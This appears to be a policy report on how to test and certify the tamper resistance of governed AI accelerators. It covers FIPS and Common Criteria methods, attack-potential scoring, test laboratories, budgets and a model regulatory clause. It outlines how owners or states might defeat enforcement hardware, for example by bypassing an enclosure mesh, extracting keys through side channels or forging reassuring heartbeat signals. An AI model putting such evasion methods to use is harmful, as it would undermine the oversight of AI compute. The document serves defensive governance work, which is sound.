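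The response to an attack raises the same problem. The SPU300 has sensors for light, temperature, voltage, clock frequency and short pulses. When one detects something unusual, it alerts the block's processor or resets it, but neither response disables the whole phone. An accelerator with the same block would need extra circuits to turn a local alarm into a permanent shutdown, and these circuits would be outside the certified target.

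The owner could also feed the block false information. If the computing circuits report only half of the operations they perform, the block will store the false total securely and sign it with a genuine key. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing several measurements, such as power use, memory activity and network traffic, so that an owner would have to falsify all of them. Evaluators examining only the block would not learn whether the comparison works.

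Even the software that enforces the rules might be outside the target of evaluation. To keep the evaluation to a reasonable size, Qualcomm excludes the applications that run on the SPU300. A program that checks an accelerator's operating licence would be such an application, so the manufacturer would have to pay for a composite evaluation to include it.

The draft European standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) would not close these gaps. It is meant to let manufacturers show that they comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and it applies the same requirements to separate security chips and to blocks inside larger processors. It also leaves out applications.

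### Scoring attacks on an enclosure

Besides FIPS checks on the enclosure and smartcard attacks on the chip, another option is the Common Criteria method that European certification bodies have for "hardware devices with security boxes", which are products that rely partly on a protective case. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) explains how evaluators score attacks on them.

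The method has annexes for payment terminals, encryption modules, tachographs and smart meters. Tachographs record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel, and smart meters record energy use. The person who holds either device may profit from a false record, so these two devices resemble a governed AI chip in a way that a bank card does not.

Evaluators consider attackers who dissolve the resin, bypass the mesh, or cut through the case by hand or with milling machines, lasers or water jets. They also consider attacks on the sensors, the backup battery and the processor that erases the keys. An attacker may be able to locate these parts with X-ray images. A Level 4 tester might try some of the same attacks, but these evaluators also have to estimate what each successful attack would require.

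The scale resembles the one for smartcards, with separate points for identification and exploitation. A device needs at least 35 points to resist attackers with high attack potential, compared with 31 for a smartcard. An attack also scores points if the attacker has a limited window of opportunity, as with a payment terminal in a busy shop. The owner of an AI accelerator has unlimited access to it, so the owner's attack scores no points for this factor.

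Suppose an expert finds a way through the hypothetical accelerator's mesh beside the heat exchanger, stops the tamper response and extracts the key. The expert practises on five accelerators loaded with test keys. The attack takes more than a month to develop and up to a week to repeat.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over one month: 5 | Up to one week: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 2 | Expert: 3 |
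| Knowledge | Sensitive: 3 | 0 |
| Samples | Five with test keys: 8 | One in normal use: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| **Subtotal** | **21** | **14** |

The total is 35, just enough for the highest rating. If the expert had needed only four practice units, the samples would have added 4 points instead of 8, giving a total of 31 and a moderate rating. The fifth unit costs $30,000, a small expense for someone who owns 10,000 of them.

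The effect can be larger, because an attack that uses up more than ten fully working devices during identification earns 20 points for samples alone. The Joint Interpretation Library requires a strong justification for an unusually high number of samples, and evaluators must check whether better design information would reduce the number. Even so, the accelerator would gain points for a cost that its owner could easily afford. The points would need recalibrating before being used for AI hardware.

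The security target for a governed AI chip would also have to list, as an asset, the rule that the accelerator stops when it lacks permission. For every attack on an enclosure, the method gives the main impact as disclosure, either of the circuit board's layout or of data travelling across it, and an attack is complete only when the attacker reaches an asset listed in the security target. If the rule were listed, evaluators could follow one attack through the enclosure, across the wiring and into the computing circuits, and the gap between the other two tests would disappear.

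Payment terminals offer a precedent for the pass mark. The Joint Interpretation Library based its scoring tables on earlier ones for terminals. The card industry's rules, PCI PTS, also use points. Versions from the 2010s required an attack on a terminal's tamper protection to score at least 26 in total and at least 13 for exploitation. For an attack that extracted the keys protecting PINs, the minimums were 35 and 15.

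The separate minimum for exploitation is valuable because it stops a device from passing merely because an attack is hard to find. The smartcard scale has no such minimum. With a minimum of 13, the chip in the earlier example would have failed AVA_VAN.5 instead of passing, because the voltage pulse that defeated it scored only 7 points for exploitation.

### What AI governance researchers propose

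Petrie and Aarne suggest that a certification process similar to FIPS 140-3 could work for the processor that enforces the rules, and that routine checks could accompany it. They mention seals and cameras like those that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They also suggest that each accelerator could regularly send a signal that all is well, and that someone should investigate if the signal stops.

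This approach would suit rival states, because each side could repeat the tests and neither would have to trust the other's evaluators. Regular inspections would also catch some tampering after certification, but they would miss an attack that leaves no trace. An owner could extract the identity key through a side channel, leave the enclosure intact, and use the key to send the reassuring signal from another computer. A standard for governed AI chips would therefore need the compulsory side-channel tests that FIPS 140-3 still lacks.

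In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with Level 4, the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them. These products show that companies can build and sell enclosures that detect intrusion and erase keys.

Their clean record is still weak evidence about state attackers. There are few such devices, their makers publish little about how the protection works, and an intelligence agency would keep a successful attack secret. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and find the cost per device hard to estimate. Without that figure, nobody can say whether a state could defeat the enclosures on ten accelerators or 10,000. The enclosures would also need changes to fit an accelerator and let out its heat. Level 4 is a reasonable minimum for an enclosure, but it should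 not be the only test.

The first argument for adversarial testing is that the defences are still unsettled. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It lists tamper protection as an open challenge and calls for protection that can withstand well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. If specialists do not yet know how to build such protection, a standards committee cannot reliably list the attacks that matter. Evaluators who can choose their own attacks have a better chance of finding the weakest point in an unfamiliar design.

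The main objection is that the result depends on who does the testing, and outsiders cannot easily check it. About 80 evaluations missed the EUCLEAK flaw, and the detailed reports stayed confidential. A government might reasonably prefer a less ambitious test that its own staff can repeat. Publishing the design, as Petrie and Aarne propose, would reduce this problem because each government could then hire its own team to attack the same chip.

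Adversarial testing is more useful at first, while designs are new, because it can reveal which attacks need few resources. A committee could then turn those attacks into fixed tests for later products and production batches. If the committee wrote the fixed tests first, it would have to guess which attacks to include, and manufacturers would design their chips to pass tests based on those guesses.

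### Large chips, large fleets and later firmware

Some problems would remain even if the manufacturer obtained every certificate discussed here. The first is the chip's size. To examine all 80 billion transistors of an H100 in the SPU300's 40.4 weeks, evaluators would have to cover nearly 14,000 every second of the working day. In practice, they would read higher-level design files, and much of the chip consists of repeated circuits, but they would still have to leave most of it unexamined.

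Attacks take longer on a large chip as well. Suppose a laboratory scans an 800-square-millimetre chip with a laser, stopping every thousandth of a millimetre and testing 1,000 positions a second. One pass would take about nine days, and 100 passes, each timed to a different moment in the chip's operation, would take about two and a half years. The same 100 passes over a one-square-millimetre security block would take just over a day. Evaluators therefore have good reason to concentrate on the block, but this works only if the manufacturer can show that nothing elsewhere on the chip can override it.

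A laboratory examines a few samples, while an owner may have thousands of accelerators to choose from. If 1% of enclosures have a badly made mesh and the laboratory tests five, it has a 95% chance of seeing no defective one. An owner of 10,000 accelerators would have about 100 with the defect. If X-rays revealed the defect without triggering a sensor, the owner could pick out those units before cutting into any of them.

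One broken accelerator can also weaken the security of others. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each accelerator encrypts its outgoing data with one key and gives that key to every approved recipient. An attacker who breaks a single recipient can read or forge messages from every accelerator that sends data to it. In a cluster of 1,000 accelerators that all exchange data, the attacker would get 999 other accelerators' keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest occasional signatures to make forgery harder, but those would not stop the attacker from reading the messages. Neither a FIPS laboratory nor a smartcard laboratory would normally test a whole cluster.

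**Firmware updates.** The SPU300's certificate applies to one version of its software. Qualcomm can issue a newer version, and counters in the block stop anyone from reinstalling an older one. The counters prevent an attacker from bringing back a flaw that Qualcomm has fixed, but they may also prevent an updated chip from returning to the version that the laboratory tested.

Governed AI chips would need updates more than most security chips, because the rules they enforce may change. Petrie and Aarne want a chip to accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approve it. PP-0117 has an optional set of requirements for secure updates, so evaluators can test whether the block rejects unauthorised firmware. But they cannot test firmware that has not been written yet, and an approved update might remove a repeated check that protected the chip from voltage pulses, or change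 a calculation so that its timing reveals the key.

New side-channel and fault tests would be the obvious remedy. ENISA's guideline is one to three person-months for software on a certified chip, so a manufacturer that released firmware every month would need up to three evaluators working continuously. It could avoid much of this work by putting the code that uses the key and checks licences in a small module, separate from the rest of the firmware, and changing that module as rarely as possible.

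## Commissioning a test that would mean something

No certification scheme offers a ready-made test for a governed AI chip, so a regulator, treaty body or large buyer would have to write its own specification. The most demanding published model is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a series of assurance levels for audits of AI companies. According to Ansari, auditors at the highest level would inspect sites at short notice, monitor continuously for deception and carry out "destructive testing of hardware samples". Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

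Smartcard laboratories routinely destroy chips during testing, so destroying them is easier than deciding who should test an AI accelerator, who should pay and how long the testing should last.

### Who should test

A FIPS laboratory is easy to hire in North America, and its fixed tests suit repeated checks. A regulator could use one to confirm that the mesh in each production batch still shuts the accelerator down. But a FIPS laboratory's accreditation is not evidence that its staff are skilled at attacking chips, so it should not do the main test.

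A smartcard laboratory has that skill, owns most of the machines and knows how to estimate what an attack requires. It usually works for the chip makers whose products it judges, on a budget of a few person-months.

A government team could come closest to imitating a state attacker, because it may know classified techniques. But it also has a conflict of interest, since an intelligence agency that finds a way to defeat the chip may prefer to keep the method secret and use it against another country's chips.

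Little is public about how governments do this work. The US Defense Department has an anti-tamper programme for weapons that an enemy might capture or a foreign buyer might take apart. A public directive puts the Air Force in charge, but the department does not publish its detailed technical guidance or test results, so outsiders cannot compare its standard with AVA_VAN.5. The EU is a little more open about encryption products for classified information. The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2026) shows the approved products, and the Council updates it when it withdraws an approval. A government team testing AI chips could likewise publish its verdict and the exact version it tested while keeping its methods secret.

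Several rival teams would be less likely to all miss the same weakness, provided that none starts from another's report. IFP, a US think tank, suggests that competing teams developing the hardware can explore several ideas at once, while a single organisation can work faster. In testing, the wider search is usually worth more than the speed.

A sponsor can use all four in turn. A smartcard laboratory should go first, so that the sponsor doesn't pay three teams to find the same cheap voltage-pulse attack. Once the manufacturer has fixed what the laboratory finds, rival teams, including one from a government, can attack the corrected chip. FIPS laboratories can then check production batches.

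### Few laboratories, mostly in Europe

Smartcard laboratories are scarce. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, lists five companies with full or provisional licences for the EUCC's "high" level. The *List of notified conformity assessment bodies (CABs)* from Germany's BSI adds a sixth. CEA-Leti is probably a seventh, because ENISA's certificate database lists it as a laboratory and EMVCo, the payment-card standards body, recognises it for chip evaluations.

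| Laboratory | Main site | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SGS Brightsight | Delft, Netherlands | Full TrustCB licence |
| TÜV Informationstechnik | Essen, Germany | Full TrustCB licence; on the German list for smartcards |
| SRC | Bonn, Germany | On the German list for smartcards |
| Applus+ | Barcelona, Spain | Provisional TrustCB licence |
| Keysight Riscure | Delft, Netherlands | Provisional TrustCB licence |
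| Serma | Pessac, France | Provisional TrustCB licence |
| CEA-Leti | Grenoble, France | In the EU certificate database |

A provisional licence means the laboratory has met TrustCB's other requirements but has not yet completed an evaluation for TrustCB under that scheme. The laboratory may still be experienced. Keysight Riscure, for example, held a full licence under the Dutch national scheme that the EUCC replaced.

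A sponsor should ask for the technical domain as well as the level, because asking for "high" is not enough. The EUCC's high level starts at AVA_VAN.3, and the German list includes atsec's laboratory at that level, but not for smartcards or for devices with security boxes.

These laboratories may soon be busier, so a sponsor who needs a team for a year should reserve it well ahead. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts secure elements, the separate security chips in phones and cards, in a category that requires third-party assessment, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025). Under the act, EU countries must try to have enough assessment bodies by December 11, 2026 to avoid bottlenecks, as Hannes Snellman's *Notification of Conformity Assessment Bodies* shows.

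### The US scheme and recognition across borders

Common Criteria's *Licensed Laboratories* has eight US entries, none of which is on TrustCB's list or the German one. These laboratories work mainly for the US Common Criteria scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, which the National Security Agency runs. The scheme evaluates commercial products such as operating systems, network equipment and mobile devices against approved protection profiles. These profiles prescribe most of the tests in advance and generally require only basic vulnerability analysis, so the scheme is closer to conformance testing than to smartcard evaluation.

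A European AVA_VAN.5 certificate does not fill the gap automatically, because worldwide recognition stops at AVA_VAN.2. The European Commission's regulation has an article on mutual recognition with non-EU countries, which could support an agreement to recognize higher levels.

There is a precedent for accepting laboratories across the Atlantic. Under a checklist from NIST (2025), US accreditation bodies assess American organisations that want to judge the cybersecurity of radio equipment under EU law, and NIST notifies the European Commission of those that qualify. Radio equipment is much easier to test than a security chip, but a similar procedure could let the US accept European laboratories. A US regulator might not need a treaty, because it could name acceptable foreign laboratories in its own rules.

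### Who pays, and who sees the design

A manufacturer that pays for its own test can take its next product to another laboratory. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. It also proposes a non-profit body to oversee auditors under government-approved standards, modelled on the one that has supervised US financial auditors since the Enron scandal. The new body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the accreditation of auditors who did poor work.

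Laboratories can have other ties to the products they judge. Keysight sells "pre-evaluations", in which its experts look for weaknesses while the design is still cheap to change. This probably leads to better chips, but evaluators who have already reviewed a countermeasure may be slow to doubt it later. Some companies also have two roles in the EUCC, such as DEKRA, which ENISA's database lists as both a laboratory and a certification body. A sponsor can avoid both problems by excluding any laboratory that advised on the design and giving the final decision to a separate organisation.

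The simplest way to fund the test is for the manufacturer to pay the regulator a fee on each chip. The regulator hires the laboratory and owns the report. The manufacturer should still be able to correct factual errors before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues suggest documenting the manufacturer's objections so readers can see how the auditors answered them.

US export rules cover technical data as well as chips, and showing controlled data to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. A US manufacturer might therefore need a licence before evaluators from Delft or Essen could read its design files. The regulator should settle this before the contract starts, because evaluators without the files could spend most of their budget reconstructing circuits.

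Publishing the design of the parts that enforce the rules would largely remove the problem for those parts. IFP argues for open development because it lets outsiders test the hardware and come to trust it. But no manufacturer is likely to publish the rest of a leading accelerator, and evaluators need to see at least the parts an owner could use to bypass the published ones.

### States that distrust each other's laboratories

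Under a treaty, neither side would accept a chip that only the other side had tested. The laboratories in the table are all in Europe, and China might not consider a Dutch or German company neutral in a dispute with the United States. China probably has capable teams of its own, but the Western lists contain little evidence about them. For example, EMVCo recognises a Beijing laboratory, the Bank Card Test Center, for mobile-payment software but not for chips.

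One option is a shared laboratory in a country that both sides trust. Ansari describes a similar proposal for checking AI training records, in which the parties would agree on a neutral computing cluster and run the checks there. A neutral laboratory with the right machines and staff would be harder to find than a neutral cluster, because few countries have such a laboratory.

A joint team would let each side watch the other's work. But everyone on the team would learn every successful attack, including those that work on chips already in use. Experts from a state laboratory might also hold back their best techniques to avoid revealing them.

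The states could instead attack the same chip separately, each in its own laboratory. This keeps their techniques secret, but a state that succeeds can pretend it failed. It may want to hide the flaw so that it can cheat, although the same flaw would let its rival cheat too. A rival's report that its attacks failed is therefore weak evidence that the chip is secure. A reasonable compromise is for the states to test separately, then have a joint team reproduce any attack that either side reports. The treaty should also include other ways to detect cheating, such as inspections, so that it does not depend entirely on the chip.

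In any of these arrangements, the inspectors should pick chips at random from finished stock, seal them and take them to the laboratory themselves. If the manufacturer chose the samples, it could supply carefully made chips that differ from those it sells.

Random selection also gives some protection against altered chips, but finding a rare alteration takes many samples. If someone at the factory has altered 1% of a large batch, inspectors need to examine 299 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, because 0.99^299 is about 5%. Destroying 299 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost almost $9 million. Inspectors could instead X-ray all 299, compare their power use and cut open only the few that look unusual, but this might miss a change to a handful of transistors.

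### An illustrative budget

The following budget starts from the Joint Interpretation Library's guideline of about three person-months for testing a new smartcard chip. All other figures, including the labour cost of $30,000 per person-month, are invented for illustration. The last column assumes three teams of ten people, each working for a year.

| | Security block only | Whole accelerator | State-level attack |
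|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Person-months | 3 | 18 | 360 |
| Labour | $90,000 | $540,000 | $10,800,000 |
| Accelerators destroyed | 5 | 20 | 150 |
| Cost of accelerators | $150,000 | $600,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Extra equipment | $10,000 | $360,000 | $6,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$250,000** | **$1,500,000** | **$21,300,000** |

In the two smaller tests, the accelerators cost more than the people, so a sponsor might try to save money by supplying fewer samples. The evaluators would then avoid risky attacks for fear of destroying their last chips. A sponsor could instead save money by letting them practise opening packages on chips that failed the factory's quality checks for unrelated reasons.

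The state-level test would add about $21, or 0.07%, to the price of each accelerator in a production run of one million. In a run of 10,000, it would add $2,130, or about 7%. That is more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation, so a small manufacturer could not reasonably pay for the test alone. Several manufacturers could share the cost by using the same security block and enclosure, although a flaw in either would then affect all of them.

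IFP estimates that about $30 million over three years could turn hardware of this kind into a mature prototype ready for industry to take over. A serious test could cost around 70% as much, so a funder should plan for it from the start.

### When to stop

An ordinary evaluation goes no further than what the specified attacker could do. If the sponsor wants to know how much a state would have to spend, the teams should use their whole budget even if they succeed early, and repeat each successful attack on several more chips. The later chips will give a much better idea of the cost of attacking 10,000 than the first one does.

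Rival teams also make it possible to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws that exist, the total is 20:

total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would rise to 60. The teams would have found only 20 of those 60, and the sponsor should pay for more work.

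This method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, and neither assumption is quite true. A flaw like EUCLEAK, which everyone overlooked for years, would not affect the overlap, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. It can therefore justify more testing but cannot prove that testing is complete.

### How long a result lasts

An AI chip stays useful at the frontier for 2.7 to 3.9 years, while an EUCC certificate can last five years. Certificates under the worldwide Common Criteria agreement also stay on the main list for five years, then move to an archive unless someone extends them, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2026). A single test could therefore cover a chip's whole useful life at the frontier, even if attacks improved greatly.

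The EU rules allow earlier checks. In the text that Lexaris reproduces, the certificate holder can request a new vulnerability assessment to confirm that the product still resists current attacks. A manufacturer that fears the result has little reason to request one, so the regulator needs its own right to demand it. The work also needs funding, and Eurosmart (2023) complained that a draft of the EUCC rules did not specify who would pay to monitor certified products.

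When threats change but the product does not, the same laboratory carries out the reassessment and reuses its earlier results. This saves time, but it means the evaluators have to find their own mistakes. A different laboratory should do at least every second reassessment. If the product fails and loses its certificate, the European Commission's amended rules allow a new certificate with a different scope. Buyers should compare the two scopes, because the manufacturer may have obtained the new certificate by leaving out the part that failed.

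AI is another reason to retest often. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic to consider when estimating how long an attacker needs to find a software flaw. If agents reduce that time from months to days, the chip's score is out of date even though the chip has not changed. New firmware also needs testing before release if it changes the code that uses the keys or enforces the rules.

FIPS certificates have a different timing problem. In 2024, vendors commonly waited more than a year for the CMVP to review a module, and that December NIST added an "interim validation" procedure to the programme's manual. A one-year wait would use up a quarter to a third of an AI chip's useful life at the frontier, or slightly more. Common Criteria evaluations also take months. jtsec, a Spanish security company, plans about 27 weeks for a product at EAL4, including seven weeks of vulnerability analysis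 and eight for the certification body's review. Evaluating an accelerator at AVA_VAN.5 would take longer.

When FIPS 140-2 ended on September 21, 2026, a vendor whose replacement module was still in the queue was left without an active certificate for it, although its hardware was as strong as the day before. A regulator that makes a FIPS certificate a condition of sale should check recent waiting times in NIST's public list of modules in process before setting a deadline. If the deadline is too early, the regulator will probably have to grant exemptions.

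### Bounties and breaks after deployment

A public bounty pays outsiders who report a working attack. Some buyers could pay more than the bounty. For example, an owner who would gain $5,000 from each of 10,000 chips could pay up to $50 million for a working attack. But many researchers would never sell to such an owner, and a bounty gives them a reason to spend months on a chip they might otherwise ignore.

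Most researchers could not afford the chip, so the sponsor should lend them accelerators or sell a cheap test board with the same security block. Roche developed the EUCLEAK attack on an inexpensive smartcard. He nearly gave up before it worked, so bounties should also reward partial results, such as a small leak that does not yet reveal a key. The rules also need to protect researchers from lawsuits and set a date after which they may publish.

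The regulator should decide in advance how it will respond if someone breaks a chip already in use. It should first have the attack reproduced and estimate how much effort each further chip would take. If the attack takes a month per chip, more frequent inspections may be enough while the manufacturer prepares a fix. If anyone can repeat it in minutes, the regulator has to assume that every affected chip may be unrestricted.

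Short operating licences help with the repair because, if a chip needs a new licence every month, the regulator can withhold the next one until the owner installs the corrected firmware. This does not work if the attack bypasses the licence check or if the flaw is in hardware. The manufacturer then has to replace the chips, so the purchase contract should state who pays for that. The regulator should also warn every government that uses the same component, whatever product contains it.

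### A model requirement

A regulator could put the following ten clauses into a rule, treaty annex or purchase contract. If it cannot afford all of them, it should keep the first two, because even an excellent test of the wrong part against the wrong attacker is of little use.

| Clause | Reason | Sign of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. **Target.** The test covers the keys, usage counter, enforcement software, tamper response, the circuit that stops the chip and the wiring between them. | An owner will attack whatever the test leaves out. | The certificate covers only a security block, or a renewed one has a narrower scope. |
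| 2. **Attacker.** The testers imitate a lawful owner with private access, spare chips and help from a state laboratory. | The owner wants the protections to fail. | The security target assumes a trusted building or operator. |
| 3. **Independence.** The regulator chooses and pays the testers from a fee on each chip. | Testers may go easy on a customer who can leave. | The manufacturer proposes a laboratory that advised on the design. |
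| 4. **Access.** Every team receives the design files, source code and open samples before its time starts to run. | Attackers may steal the design or have years to reconstruct it. | Files arrive late, or the report lists parts that the testers could not see. |
| 5. **Samples.** Inspectors choose chips at random from finished stock and deliver them to the testers. | Specially made samples could hide defects or alterations. | The manufacturer insists on delivering the samples itself. |
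| 6. **Rival teams.** At least two teams work separately and submit their findings before they see each other's. | One team may miss what another notices. | The teams share a subcontractor, or their reports contain the same mistakes. |
| 7. **Effort.** The contract fixes the minimum person-months of attack work, and testing continues after the first success. | The sponsor needs to know the cost of repeating an attack. | Most of the hours go to paperwork, or the work ends at the pass mark. |
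| 8. **Pass mark.** The report gives the cost of the first break and of each further chip, with a separate minimum for each. | A chip can score well because an attack is hard to find, although it is easy to repeat. | The manufacturer publishes only a total score or the word "pass". |
| 9. **Retesting.** The testers check changes to enforcement code before release and reassess the whole chip every year, with a new laboratory at least every second time. | Attacks improve, and an update can remove a protection. | Firmware in use differs from the tested version, or every update counts as "minor". |
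| 10. **Breaks.** The manufacturer reports any suspected break within three days, funds a public bounty and pays for repairs or replacement. | The regulator can limit the damage only if it knows about the attack. | Researchers have to sign secrecy agreements with no end date, or security fixes appear without an explanation. |
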